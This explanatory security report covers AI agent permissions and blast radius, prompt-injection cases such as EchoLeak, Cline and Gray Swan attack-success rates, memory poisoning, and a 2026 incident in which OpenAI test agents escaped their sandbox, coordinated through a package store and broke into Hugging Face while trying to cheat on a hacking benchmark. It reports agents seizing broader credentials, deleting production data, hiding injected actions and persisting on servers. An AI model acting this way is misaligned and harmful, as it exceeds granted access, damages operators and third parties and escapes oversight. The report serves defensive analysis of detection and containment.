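A hypothetical company has four projects on a hosting service. Each project has a production database of 60,000 customer records and a staging database of 2,000 test records, and one call deletes one database. An agent is supposed to work in one project's staging environment. The table shows what the agent could delete with different tokens.

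| What the token covers | Blast radius (records) | Most that one call can delete |
|---|---:|---:|
| The whole account | 248,000 | 60,000 |
| One project | 62,000 | 60,000 |
| One project's staging environment | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Domain settings only | 0 | 0 |

If the agent deletes a production database in one call, the company loses 60,000 records no matter how soon the alert comes. With a staging token, the same mistake deletes at most 2,000 test records, even if no one is monitoring the agent.

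However, narrowing an agent's permissions reduces the damage one call can do only if it blocks the most destructive call. Replacing the account token with a project token cuts the blast radius by three quarters, but the worst single call still deletes 60,000 records, as many as before.

The smaller blast radius does help if the agent keeps deleting databases. With the account token and one call every five seconds, it could delete all four production databases within 15 seconds of the first call. Detecting and stopping it less than five seconds after that call would save three of them, or 180,000 records. A project token would save the same three without any monitoring.

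A more careful model would also reduce the expected loss by making the worst possible call less often. If the agent makes that call in one task out of 1,000, the expected loss per task is 60 records with the project token and 2 with the staging token. An agent with the project token would have to make the call 30 times less often to bring its expected loss down to 2 records.

The 48,000-file deletion falls between damage done by a single call and damage that builds up steadily. The agent deleted live files at an average of about 470 a second. If the pace was even, stopping it after 30 seconds would have saved roughly 34,000 of them, but someone or something would have had to detect the problem, decide to act and stop the agent within that time. If the agent's account had been able to read the live files but not delete them, all 48,218 would have been saved.

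### How often agents use more access than they need

Excess permission does no harm until an agent uses it, and researchers have begun to measure how readily agents do. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks in fields such as databases, healthcare and computer infrastructure. Each task offered the agent six tools, three with narrow permissions and three with broad ones. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete the task, so an agent never needed a broad one.

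The researchers then made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary faults unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The agent had up to five turns to retry, switch to another narrow tool or move to a broad one. The main measure was the share of tasks in which it used a broad tool while an untried narrow one was still available.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The models most often chose tools that gave them administrator powers or skipped a safety check, and less often chose tools that acted on more users or systems.

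About nine in ten of GPT-5.2's unnecessary uses of broad tools came after a narrow one had failed. It went straight to a broad tool in 5 tasks, switched to one after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. This resembles Crane's account, in which the agent hit a credential problem in staging and went looking for a more powerful token. Telling the models to prefer narrow tools helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Further training on choosing between narrow and broad tools reduced the problem substantially.

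*FORTIS* (2026), which also tested agents under ordinary conditions with no attacker, found another way they make the same mistake. When a request covered several items, models took this as a reason to use a tool with access to everything, even though they could have used a narrow tool on each item in turn. In the earlier customer database example, an agent asked to correct 2,000 addresses might choose a command that can rewrite all 60,000 records. *FORTIS* reports this pattern across model families, which is compatible with the wide range of rates that Yang and colleagues found, since models can share a tendency but differ in how often they act on it.

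Neither test measures how many deployed agents have excess permissions. Yang and colleagues made a broad tool available in every task, which real operators may or may not do. The agent also had permission to use every tool, so the benchmark does not measure how often agents search for credentials that nobody gave them, as the PocketOS agent did.

### What narrow permissions cost

The main objection to least privilege is the work it takes. Someone has to find out what each task needs, create a suitable token, store it safely and replace it when it expires. A company whose agents use ten services, each with a staging and a production environment, would need 20 tokens just to keep the two environments apart, and more to separate reading from deleting. If a token is too narrow, the agent gets stuck mid-task. The quickest remedy is to issue a broad one, and people then have little reason to narrow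 it.

Railway's explanation partly supports this. Abdelwahab describes the account-wide token as the result of "the path of least resistance", which suggests that a strict policy will fail if the broad option is the easiest to pick. But this is one company's view of one incident, so we can't infer from it how often people grant too much access for convenience.

The benchmark results suggest a second drawback of narrow permissions. They cause more refusals, and agents in the tests switched to broader tools after failures. Yang and colleagues simulated technical faults, so an agent might react differently to being denied permission. But if it does look for another way, narrowing its own token could make it more likely to use a powerful one left in a nearby file. Least privilege for agents therefore also requires removing stray tokens from anywhere the agent can read.

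Railway offers a connection for agents that avoids some of this work. The user signs in through a browser and picks which workspaces and projects the agent may use. The tokens expire quickly and are not stored on the user's disk. The connection also limits the agent to a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target. Crane objects that the connection uses the same permission system as the token involved in his incident.

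Crane also wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Several Hacker News commenters doubted that an ordinary confirmation step would help, since an agent attempting a deletion would also confirm it, and they argued for restricting permissions instead. But an agent assigned to clear out old volumes needs permission to delete volumes, and a token limited to that task can still delete the wrong one. Deletion jobs therefore need another safeguard, such as the 48-hour delay that Railway has since applied to all deletions.

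## Prompt injection: how fast planted instructions take effect

The agents that wiped PocketOS's database and Guillemot's home directory made their own mistakes. An outsider can also misuse an agent's access, without stealing a password, through prompt injection. The outsider places text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The agent may do the harm within seconds of reading the text, but the text can sit unread for weeks beforehand, and the harm can go unnoticed for weeks afterward.

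### Why an agent follows text it was only meant to read

The harness puts the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of any email, web page or file into the same prompt. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens and cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page contains a request for something else, the model may carry out both.

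Older kinds of injection are easier to block than prompt injection. A web form that expects a date can reject anything that isn't a date. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out that emails and documents are free-form language, so a program cannot check them as strictly. Developers can train a model to ignore planted instructions or mark outside text as untrusted, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

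Willison warns mainly about agents that can access private data, read text an outsider may have written, and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities prevents this kind of data theft, although an agent that cannot send anything out could still delete files. Narrower credentials limit the damage from prompt injection, as they do with accidents.

### From planting to discovery

Suppose the agent with access to 60,000 customer records also reads customers' emails. On Monday an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to export the records. The agent opens it on Thursday, when an employee asks for a summary of recent complaints, and sends the records to an outside server within 20 seconds. The company finds out five weeks later, when customers report fraud.

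| Stage | Time it can take | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| From planting to reading | Seconds to weeks, or never | When the agent next opens the material |
| From reading to acting | Usually seconds | How fast the model works |
| From acting to data sent or a change made | Seconds, or weeks if the agent stores the instruction | Whether the harm needs a later event |
| From harm to notice | Minutes to weeks, or never | Whether the harm leaves a visible trace |

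Exposure time starts at the first harmful action, so the three days the planted instructions sat in the inbox do not count towards it. During those days, a scan of incoming mail might still find the instructions before the agent reads them. Once the agent starts reading, an alert that a person has to act on will almost certainly come too late.

### Harm within a single response

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a question and Copilot drew on that email, its answer sent confidential details to an outside server as soon as it appeared on screen, without the employee clicking anything.

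Copilot read the email, followed its instructions and leaked the data in the course of one answer, though Reddy and Gujral do not give a time in seconds. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft made early repairs by April and completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers were exposed for roughly four months after Microsoft learned of the flaw. The two companies made it public on 11 June.

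Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak, a research demonstration, the first known case of prompt injection taking data from a production AI system. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against customers.

A similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, used a crafted email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and send out what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the provider's servers sent the data, so a company's monitoring of its own computers might have no record of the theft. Researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and the fix came in early August, again with no known victims.

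A warning can also arrive after the harm. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes a test in which the firm Salt Labs emailed disguised code to Manus, a general-purpose agent. Manus warned its owner about the email, but only after running the code. The attack no longer works, and the test code was harmless.

### Instructions that wait

An agent that saves notes between sessions can save a planted instruction among them. If the agent reads a malicious email on 1 March and stores the instruction, it might not act on it until it makes a payment on 31 March. Deleting the email in between would not remove the instruction from the notes. Someone who examined that day's session would find the instruction only in the agent's own notes, and would have to trace it back four weeks.

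There is little evidence on how often memory poisoning happens. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists it among four attacks that research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026. No public record of a real attack seems to give both the date an instruction was stored and the date it caused harm.

The closest dated case involves files instead of memory. It began with an agent, running Claude, that Cline's makers added on 21 December 2025 to sort bug reports. Cline is itself a programming agent, which developers install on their own computers. Anyone with an account on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code, could file a report, and the sorting agent could run commands while handling it. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident, Rizwan (2026) likens this to letting every GitHub user run those commands.

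The agent could read the code and edit bug reports but not change the code. However, it shared temporary file storage with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions, and that job had the tokens for publishing Cline itself. Altered files left in the storage would do nothing until the job ran, at about 2 a.m. UTC, and could then steal the tokens. A review of the agent's permissions alone would have missed this route, as it would have missed the stray token at PocketOS.

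Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and reported it privately on 1 January. He followed up three times before publishing it on 9 February in a blog post, *Clinejection*. By then someone else had probably exploited the flaw.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Adnan Khan reports the flaw |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly jobs fail in a way that suggests tampering |
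| 9 February | Adnan Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails him, claiming to have working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells him that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline with a token that still works |

Cline had deleted the wrong token. It had checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page did not show the stolen one. Cline removed the agent in half an hour, but the access that someone had apparently gained through it lasted another eight days. An attacker who has already taken a credential can keep doing damage after the injected agent is stopped.

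The unauthorised release was a real attack, but it is less certain that prompt injection made it possible. Adnan Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in but says he cannot confirm this. Neither his account nor Cline's identifies a bug report that carried the instructions.

### Spread through a package

Once the attacker had the token, the harm could reach people who had never used the sorting agent. The unauthorised version went to npm, the public registry where developers download JavaScript packages. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, without being asked.

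*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that a monitor run by the security vendor StepSecurity flagged the unauthorised release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline published a clean version at 19:23. If the downloads came at an even rate, replacing the release at the time of the alert would have limited them to about 120.

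Those 14 minutes are the detection latency measured from the release's publication. The latency was at least two weeks if measured from the suspected token theft to the first clear proof, although the failed nightly jobs and the anonymous email were earlier warnings. If the monitor's alert counts as the first detection, nearly all the remaining time was spent deciding what to do and stopping the release. Neither company says when Cline's staff first saw an alert. The monitor raised its alert at 3:40 a.m. Pacific time, which may explain part of the delay.

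The two companies also disagree about the harm. Rizwan says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project that poses no security risk, and that nobody took any user data. Likhith considers it dangerous because it keeps running in the background with broad access to the computer, and cites a serious flaw in versions before late January. The release installed the latest version, which presumably fixed that flaw. Still, 4,000 downloads of a program that could run commands might have done far more harm if the attacker had included malicious code.

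On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. These versions searched developers' computers for passwords and keys and posted them in public GitHub repositories. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, that the malware tried to use AI tools it found on those computers, such as Claude and Gemini.

The Nx attackers got in by putting commands in the title of a proposed code change, which an ordinary script then ran. No model had to mistake the title for an instruction, so the attack as the entry describes it was not prompt injection. AI tools came in afterwards, as part of the malware. Reports that count Nx as prompt injection therefore overstate the number of such attacks, but its timeline still shows how quickly a malicious package spreads and how long people take to remove it.

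The Nx attack came after a delay similar to Cline's. According to Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, the flaw entered the project on 21 August and a researcher tweeted about it that evening. The Nx team tried to withdraw the faulty script the next day, but it remained accessible, and the attackers used it to steal the publishing token on 24 August. They published the malware two days later.

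According to StepSecurity, the first malicious version came out at 22:32 UTC, and the first warning from a member of the public came at 00:30. CIRCL's *MAL 2025 41440*, an entry in a vulnerability database, records another malicious version 12 minutes later. By 02:44, npm had removed most of the packages. Strumpflohner says all of them were gone after four hours, but CIRCL's entry gives a much later time for two smaller packages.

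| | Nx, August 2025 | Cline, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers got in | Commands that an ordinary script ran | Probably prompt injection |
| From the theft of the token to the first bad version | 2 days | About 2 weeks, if the January signs mark the theft |
| From publication to the first known alert | 1 hour 58 minutes | 14 minutes |
| From that alert to removal or replacement | 2 hours 14 minutes for most packages | 7 hours 43 minutes |
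| Total time live | 4 hours 12 minutes for most, 11 hours 48 minutes for two | 7 hours 57 minutes |
| Who raised the alert | A member of the public | A security vendor's monitor |
| Known reach | Stolen credentials in over 1,400 public repositories | About 4,000 downloads |

The figures in the last row are not directly comparable. Strumpflohner gives about 6 million weekly installs for Nx, so around 150,000 would normally fall within four hours, but many of those would have fetched older, safe versions. TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* reports 1,400 repositories where stolen data appeared, which is not a count of people affected. A single automated system could also account for many Cline downloads by installing the package repeatedly.

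In both cases, the bad versions lacked the signed record that normally links a package to the project's own publishing system. StepSecurity's monitor detected the missing record in the Cline case, and the Nx team used it to establish that the packages had not come from their system. The same check would have missed an injected agent that published through the normal system, because its packages would have had a valid record.

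### Why nobody notices

An agent that follows a planted instruction uses its own valid credentials. When Copilot read an employee's files, it had permission to read them, and a log would show the same kind of access on any other day. Sending an email or fetching an image is also normal. The evidence of an attack is that an outsider's text led the agent to read private data and send it somewhere. A monitor that checks each action separately can miss that connection.

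Attackers can also tell the agent to hide the attack. The EchoLeak email included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, and to the employee the leak would have looked like a broken image. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested this kind of concealment, run by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI models for security flaws. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final message.

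In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. A planted message told the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would get a normal-looking list and learn about the deadline only after missing it. Most agent programs record their tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Anyone reading the record would also have to recognise that marking that email as read was wrong.

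Failed injection attempts may also go unnoticed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, found that no model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs. An agent that ignores a planted instruction usually carries on with its task, so an operator who relies on refusals to detect attacks would miss most attempts.

### How often injections succeed

The best current models resist most attacks, but how often attacks succeed varies with the test and the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July 2026 results on a Gray Swan benchmark. They come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests.

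| Model | Success on 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |

Anthropic published this comparison and makes the four models at the top, so an independent repeat would be useful. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios where it controlled a web browser. If each scenario is treated as an independent trial, a true attack success rate of about 2% could still produce zero successes in 129.

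Tests by other groups give higher rates. *INFUSE* reports that, averaged over the models it tested, 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language model and 15.4% according to fixed rules. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in the source material for compliance documents. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% against the older GPT-4o, and more than 83% against three small models that anyone can download.

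An average can also hide a high failure rate on one kind of attack. In the compliance test, Sonnet 5 failed against 10.7% of attacks on average, but against only 2% of attempts to extract data and none of the direct attempts to override its instructions. It must therefore have failed much more often against some other kind of attack. An operator would need to know which kind, since a false entry in a compliance document may matter more than a leak.

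The Gray Swan competition had many more attempts but used models from 2025. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, which a real attacker usually would not. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

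Gray Swan has since repeated the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026 that test for data theft, destruction of data and unintended payments. The organisers planned new scenarios for each round, so a lower rate in a later round could reflect harder scenarios as well as better models.

### How a small rate grows

The earlier formula for the chance of at least one harmful action in n steps, 1 − (1 − p)^n, also works for repeated attacks if the attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. An attacker making one attempt a minute would finish 100 attempts in less than two hours.

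Real attempts are not fully independent, and Gray Swan's results show how much this matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for that 2025 model at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Both these rates and the newer results can be compared with the formula.

| Model and number of attempts | Rate on 1 attempt | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
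| Claude Opus 5, 15 attempts | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 15 attempts | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates every time, and by far the most at 100 attempts. A likely reason is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the situations and never in the other half, the average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on one randomly chosen situation have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because repetition helps the attacker only in the vulnerable half.

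A low average success rate does not mean that an operator with a weak setup is safe. Injection attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition and 4.7% of the time in the test with very strong attacks. Cline's sorting agent ran on the same model, yet Adnan Khan reports that an injection worked every time he tried it on his own copy of Cline's project. He does not say how many times he tried, but he had written the injection for that agent, whose harness placed the title of each bug report directly in the prompt.

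An attacker can practise in the same way, making all the failed attempts on a private copy and sending the victim only the version that works. Limiting repeated attempts would do little against such an attacker, because the victim's agent may receive only one. The competition also produced attack strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an attacker may not need a new strategy for each target. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are already developing tools for such attacks on agents.

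Safeguards around the model can lower the rate further. In tests on 2025 models controlling a browser, adding safeguards cut the success rate of Anthropic's own automated attacker against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. One such safeguard is an inline check by a second model. It has to catch the injection before the agent acts, because one successful injection can be enough to send out everything the agent can read.

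## How long the agent break-ins of 2026 went unnoticed

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and broke in while looking for a way to cheat, without anyone having planted instructions for them to follow. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of its agents' part in it a week after it ended, although in June staff had seen agents misusing an internal service that the July agents also misused.

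In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a piece of software with a known weakness and has to produce a working attack on it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Some of these seem to be impossible. Agents stuck on the unsolved tasks caused much of the trouble, since 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses for customers.

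The sandbox had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software packages through Artifactory, an internal store. They used it to get out of the sandbox and to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone.

### Two clocks

The table sets what the agents did beside what OpenAI's staff knew or did at the time. All times in this section are UTC.

| Date and time | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
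|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Reach the internet through the package store | A team notices forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Gain administrator access to the store | No reported alert |
| 27 June | Scan the internal network | Receive an alert, investigate, and advise that the run can continue |
| 4–5 July | Overload the store, which goes down late on 4 July | Open a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July and take the store offline |
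| 6–7 July | Fail in three attempts to get out | Bring a rebuilt store online, then resume the evaluations |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reach the internet again | No reported alert |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server | No reported alert |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Run their first command on a Hugging Face server | No reported alert |
| 13 July, 08:46 | Gain administrator access to the package store a second time | No reported alert |
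| 13 July, 14:14 | Leave their last trace in the Hugging Face intrusion | No reported alert |
| 17 July | No new activity reported | Ask Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Misuse permissions inside OpenAI's own systems | Receive an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Still working on the evaluation | Begin stopping the runs |
| 20 July | Lose access as staff close accounts | Link the agents to Hugging Face and block the evaluation |
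| 29 July | No new activity reported | Shut down the last related model |

All three dated alerts came at a weekend, on Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July and Sunday 19 July. That may be chance, but agents keep running at weekends, when most staff are off.

### The alert of 27 June

A port sweep, a scan for services that accept connections, triggered an alert that reached OpenAI's staff within 28 hours of the agents gaining administrator access to the package store. The people on call traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. They then advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

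So the sweep was detected that day, but staff made the wrong decision about it. It may have looked like part of the exercise, since an agent taking a hacking test is supposed to probe computers, but OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons.

The run continued for another week, until heavy traffic from the agents brought the store down. While restoring it on 5 July, staff found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the store offline the same day and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 the next morning. They also closed the routes the agents had used.

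Even then, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, though the people on call had identified it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. OpenAI had repaired flaws in the store, but the evaluation resumed on 7 July with the same unsolved tasks. Agents reached the internet by another route at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

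Stopping the run on 27 June alone would probably not have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI restarted its evaluations within two days of confirming that the agents had taken over the store, so it might well have restarted them after a less serious incident too. Someone would also have had to find out why the agents kept trying to get out before the evaluation restarted. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

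Around 26 May, a month before the June alert, a team inside OpenAI had already noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI does not say whether that team told anyone.

### Eleven and a half days without an alert

OpenAI reports no alerts between 8 and 19 July. Yet Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count more than 70,000 messages and files that agents sent through their main message board from the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, or over 500 an hour. All of this traffic went through a service that OpenAI ran. The individual requests may have looked routine, because the agents had repurposed an ordinary function of that service, which any agent allowed to install packages could use.

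The alert finally came on 19 July, nearly six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face, when OpenAI's monitoring tool picked up unusual requests about accounts and permissions in OpenAI's own systems. The next day, staff examined an outside account that the agents had used for storage and found Hugging Face credentials in it.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own break-in. This was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The company might have taken even longer to find out if the agents had left its own systems alone.

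A public hint had come on 16 July, when Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by an autonomous agent system that appeared to be built on a security-research program and ran across many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI was running agents of that kind, but when it contacted Hugging Face the next day, it did so only as a customer worried about its data.

Republic World's *OpenAI Misses Week‑Long Breach as Rogue AI Agent Hacks Company Systems*, which carries a Reuters report, dates the first communication about the hack to around 20 July, citing Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three unnamed people. The two dates are compatible if Wolf did not count a customer's enquiry. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

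### Was it slow detection or slow decisions?

The split between the three delays depends on whether one treats the July escape as a new failure or as a continuation of the one staff had looked at in June.

| What counts as the failure | Detection latency | Decision time | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The June misuse of the package store | 4 to 28 hours | About 8 days | A few hours at most |
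| The July escape | 11 days 12 hours | Up to 5 hours 34 minutes | Unclear, probably hours |
| Both together | 4 to 28 hours | About 22 days | Unclear, probably hours |

Detection latency makes up 98% of the time between the first outside access and the moment staff began stopping runs if the July escape is treated as a separate failure. If June and July are treated as one failure, it makes up at most 5%, and nearly all the rest is decision time. During that decision time, OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July but put the agents back to work two days later.

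The agents used different flaws in July, which is a reason to count that month's incident separately. But the evaluation and the package store were the same, and OpenAI says the research model had been in training while the earlier message board was up. The combined count is more useful for preventing a repeat. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, but staff had already received an alert in June and let the run continue.

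The decision time on 19 July was short by comparison, but the agents gained further access during it. The alert came at 12:03, which was 5:03 on a Sunday morning in California. By 14:43 the agents had stolen more credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. By 15:59 they had full control of an underlying server, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account in the package store. Staff began stopping runs at 17:37. OpenAI's summary dates the first containment to 20 July, so it seems to treat the steps that closed off access, rather than the first stopped runs, as the start of containment.

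Stopping everything took longer, until ten days after the alert. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that they had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down. It then found one more version, which saw little use, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI doesn't report any harm from that last version, so the ten days are the time it took to find every copy and shouldn't be read as the duration of the damage. OpenAI is now building tools to halt all evaluation runs of one kind together.

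### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion well before OpenAI did. On 27 July it published a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the timeline's summary, which counts about 17,600 recovered actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July.

Nearly 5,000 of the 17,600 actions date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents got anything out of Hugging Face's servers. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the 17,600 failed. Hugging Face recovered the record of these actions from an outside system that the agents had taken over and used as a base, so the total may leave out anything the agents did elsewhere.

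Accounts differ slightly on when Hugging Face's systems raised the alarm. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the company's AI tools linked a number of minor warnings and recognised them as parts of one larger intrusion. The system did not treat this alert as critical, though, so nobody paged the on-call staff straight away, and Hugging Face said the delay cost it useful time. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT firm's summary of the same timeline, reports that several systems produced signals but nothing connected them during the attack.

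In the first version, part of the delay was decision time, as when an alert sits unread overnight, whereas in noze's version it was detection latency. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July fits the first version better, because the company credits linked signals with flagging the compromise. Neither summary gives a clock time for the alert, though, so the 57 hours and 36 minutes between the first leak of secrets and the last recorded action cannot be divided into detection latency and decision time. Hugging Face published the disclosure on a Thursday and referred to detecting and responding to the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that people acted on Monday 13 July, after the agents had operated through the weekend without intervention. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

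Staff ended the intrusion by shutting down the vulnerable dataset service and cutting the agents' access to the internal network. Deleting the agents' programs one at a time would not have worked, because the agents had set up some of them across 11 servers to return after deletion and had registered devices on the company's private network 181 times. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a company blog post, puts the last commands at 13:37 and the final record at 14:14, by which time the security team had cut access.

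The attack was already fading when Hugging Face's staff stopped it. According to noze, the agents took 7,677 of the recorded actions on 11 July and 3,892 on 12 July. On 13 July they took about 80 an hour, a quarter of the rate on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, so some of the agents had stopped without any action by Hugging Face.

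### How far the agents got, hour by hour

The dated steps let readers estimate what a faster response would have saved. The times for control of servers and clusters come from noze's summary, the last time comes from Hugging Face, and the rest come from OpenAI's report.

| Time since the first leak | What the agents had by then |
|---|---|
| 0 | Secrets from one Hugging Face server |
| 26 minutes | Working Hugging Face credentials on their message board |
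| 11 hours 29 minutes | The ability to run commands on a server |
| 15 hours 15 minutes | Full control of a server, later extended to 11 |
| 18 hours 5 minutes | Administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers) |
| 36 hours 50 minutes | A private 731 MB file of test material, copied to OpenAI's environment |
| 44 hours 12 minutes | Source code from Hugging Face's private repositories |
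| 57 hours 36 minutes | No further recorded actions |

A response within 11 hours could have kept the agents from running any commands. A response after 20 hours would have been too late to stop them from gaining control of several clusters, but could still have protected the source code. Either response might have achieved less than this, because when Hugging Face closed one route, the agents looked for another. Closing the first flaw would also have left them with the credentials they had shared within half an hour, so someone would have had to replace those too.

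OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one server to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Based on the 22:43 time in noze's account, this took about six and a half hours. OpenAI says the agents stole the key credential shortly before midnight, about an hour later than in noze's account. OpenAI's 13 hours also include the early morning of 12 July, when the agents started their own programs in two more clusters.

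These events don't fit the loss formula neatly because it holds the blast radius fixed, while the agents kept gaining access as each stolen credential led to the next. Nagaraj and Lee recommend counting every such route from the start, which puts the blast radius at its full size on Saturday morning. One shared credential carried administrator rights over several clusters because of a setting misconfigured years before. An inventory of the credential's permissions could have revealed the problem at any time.

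The agents damaged far less than they could reach. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently containing the test's challenges and solutions. The main production database twice rejected their connections because it accepted only approved addresses. Other controls blocked them from using a proposed code change to collect more credentials. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted in Fortune, found that every destructive cloud command from the agents had been a trial run, which the cloud service only simulates.

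So the agents' goals did much to keep the loss small. An attacker who meant to destroy data would have had more than 39 hours of administrator access in which to do it.

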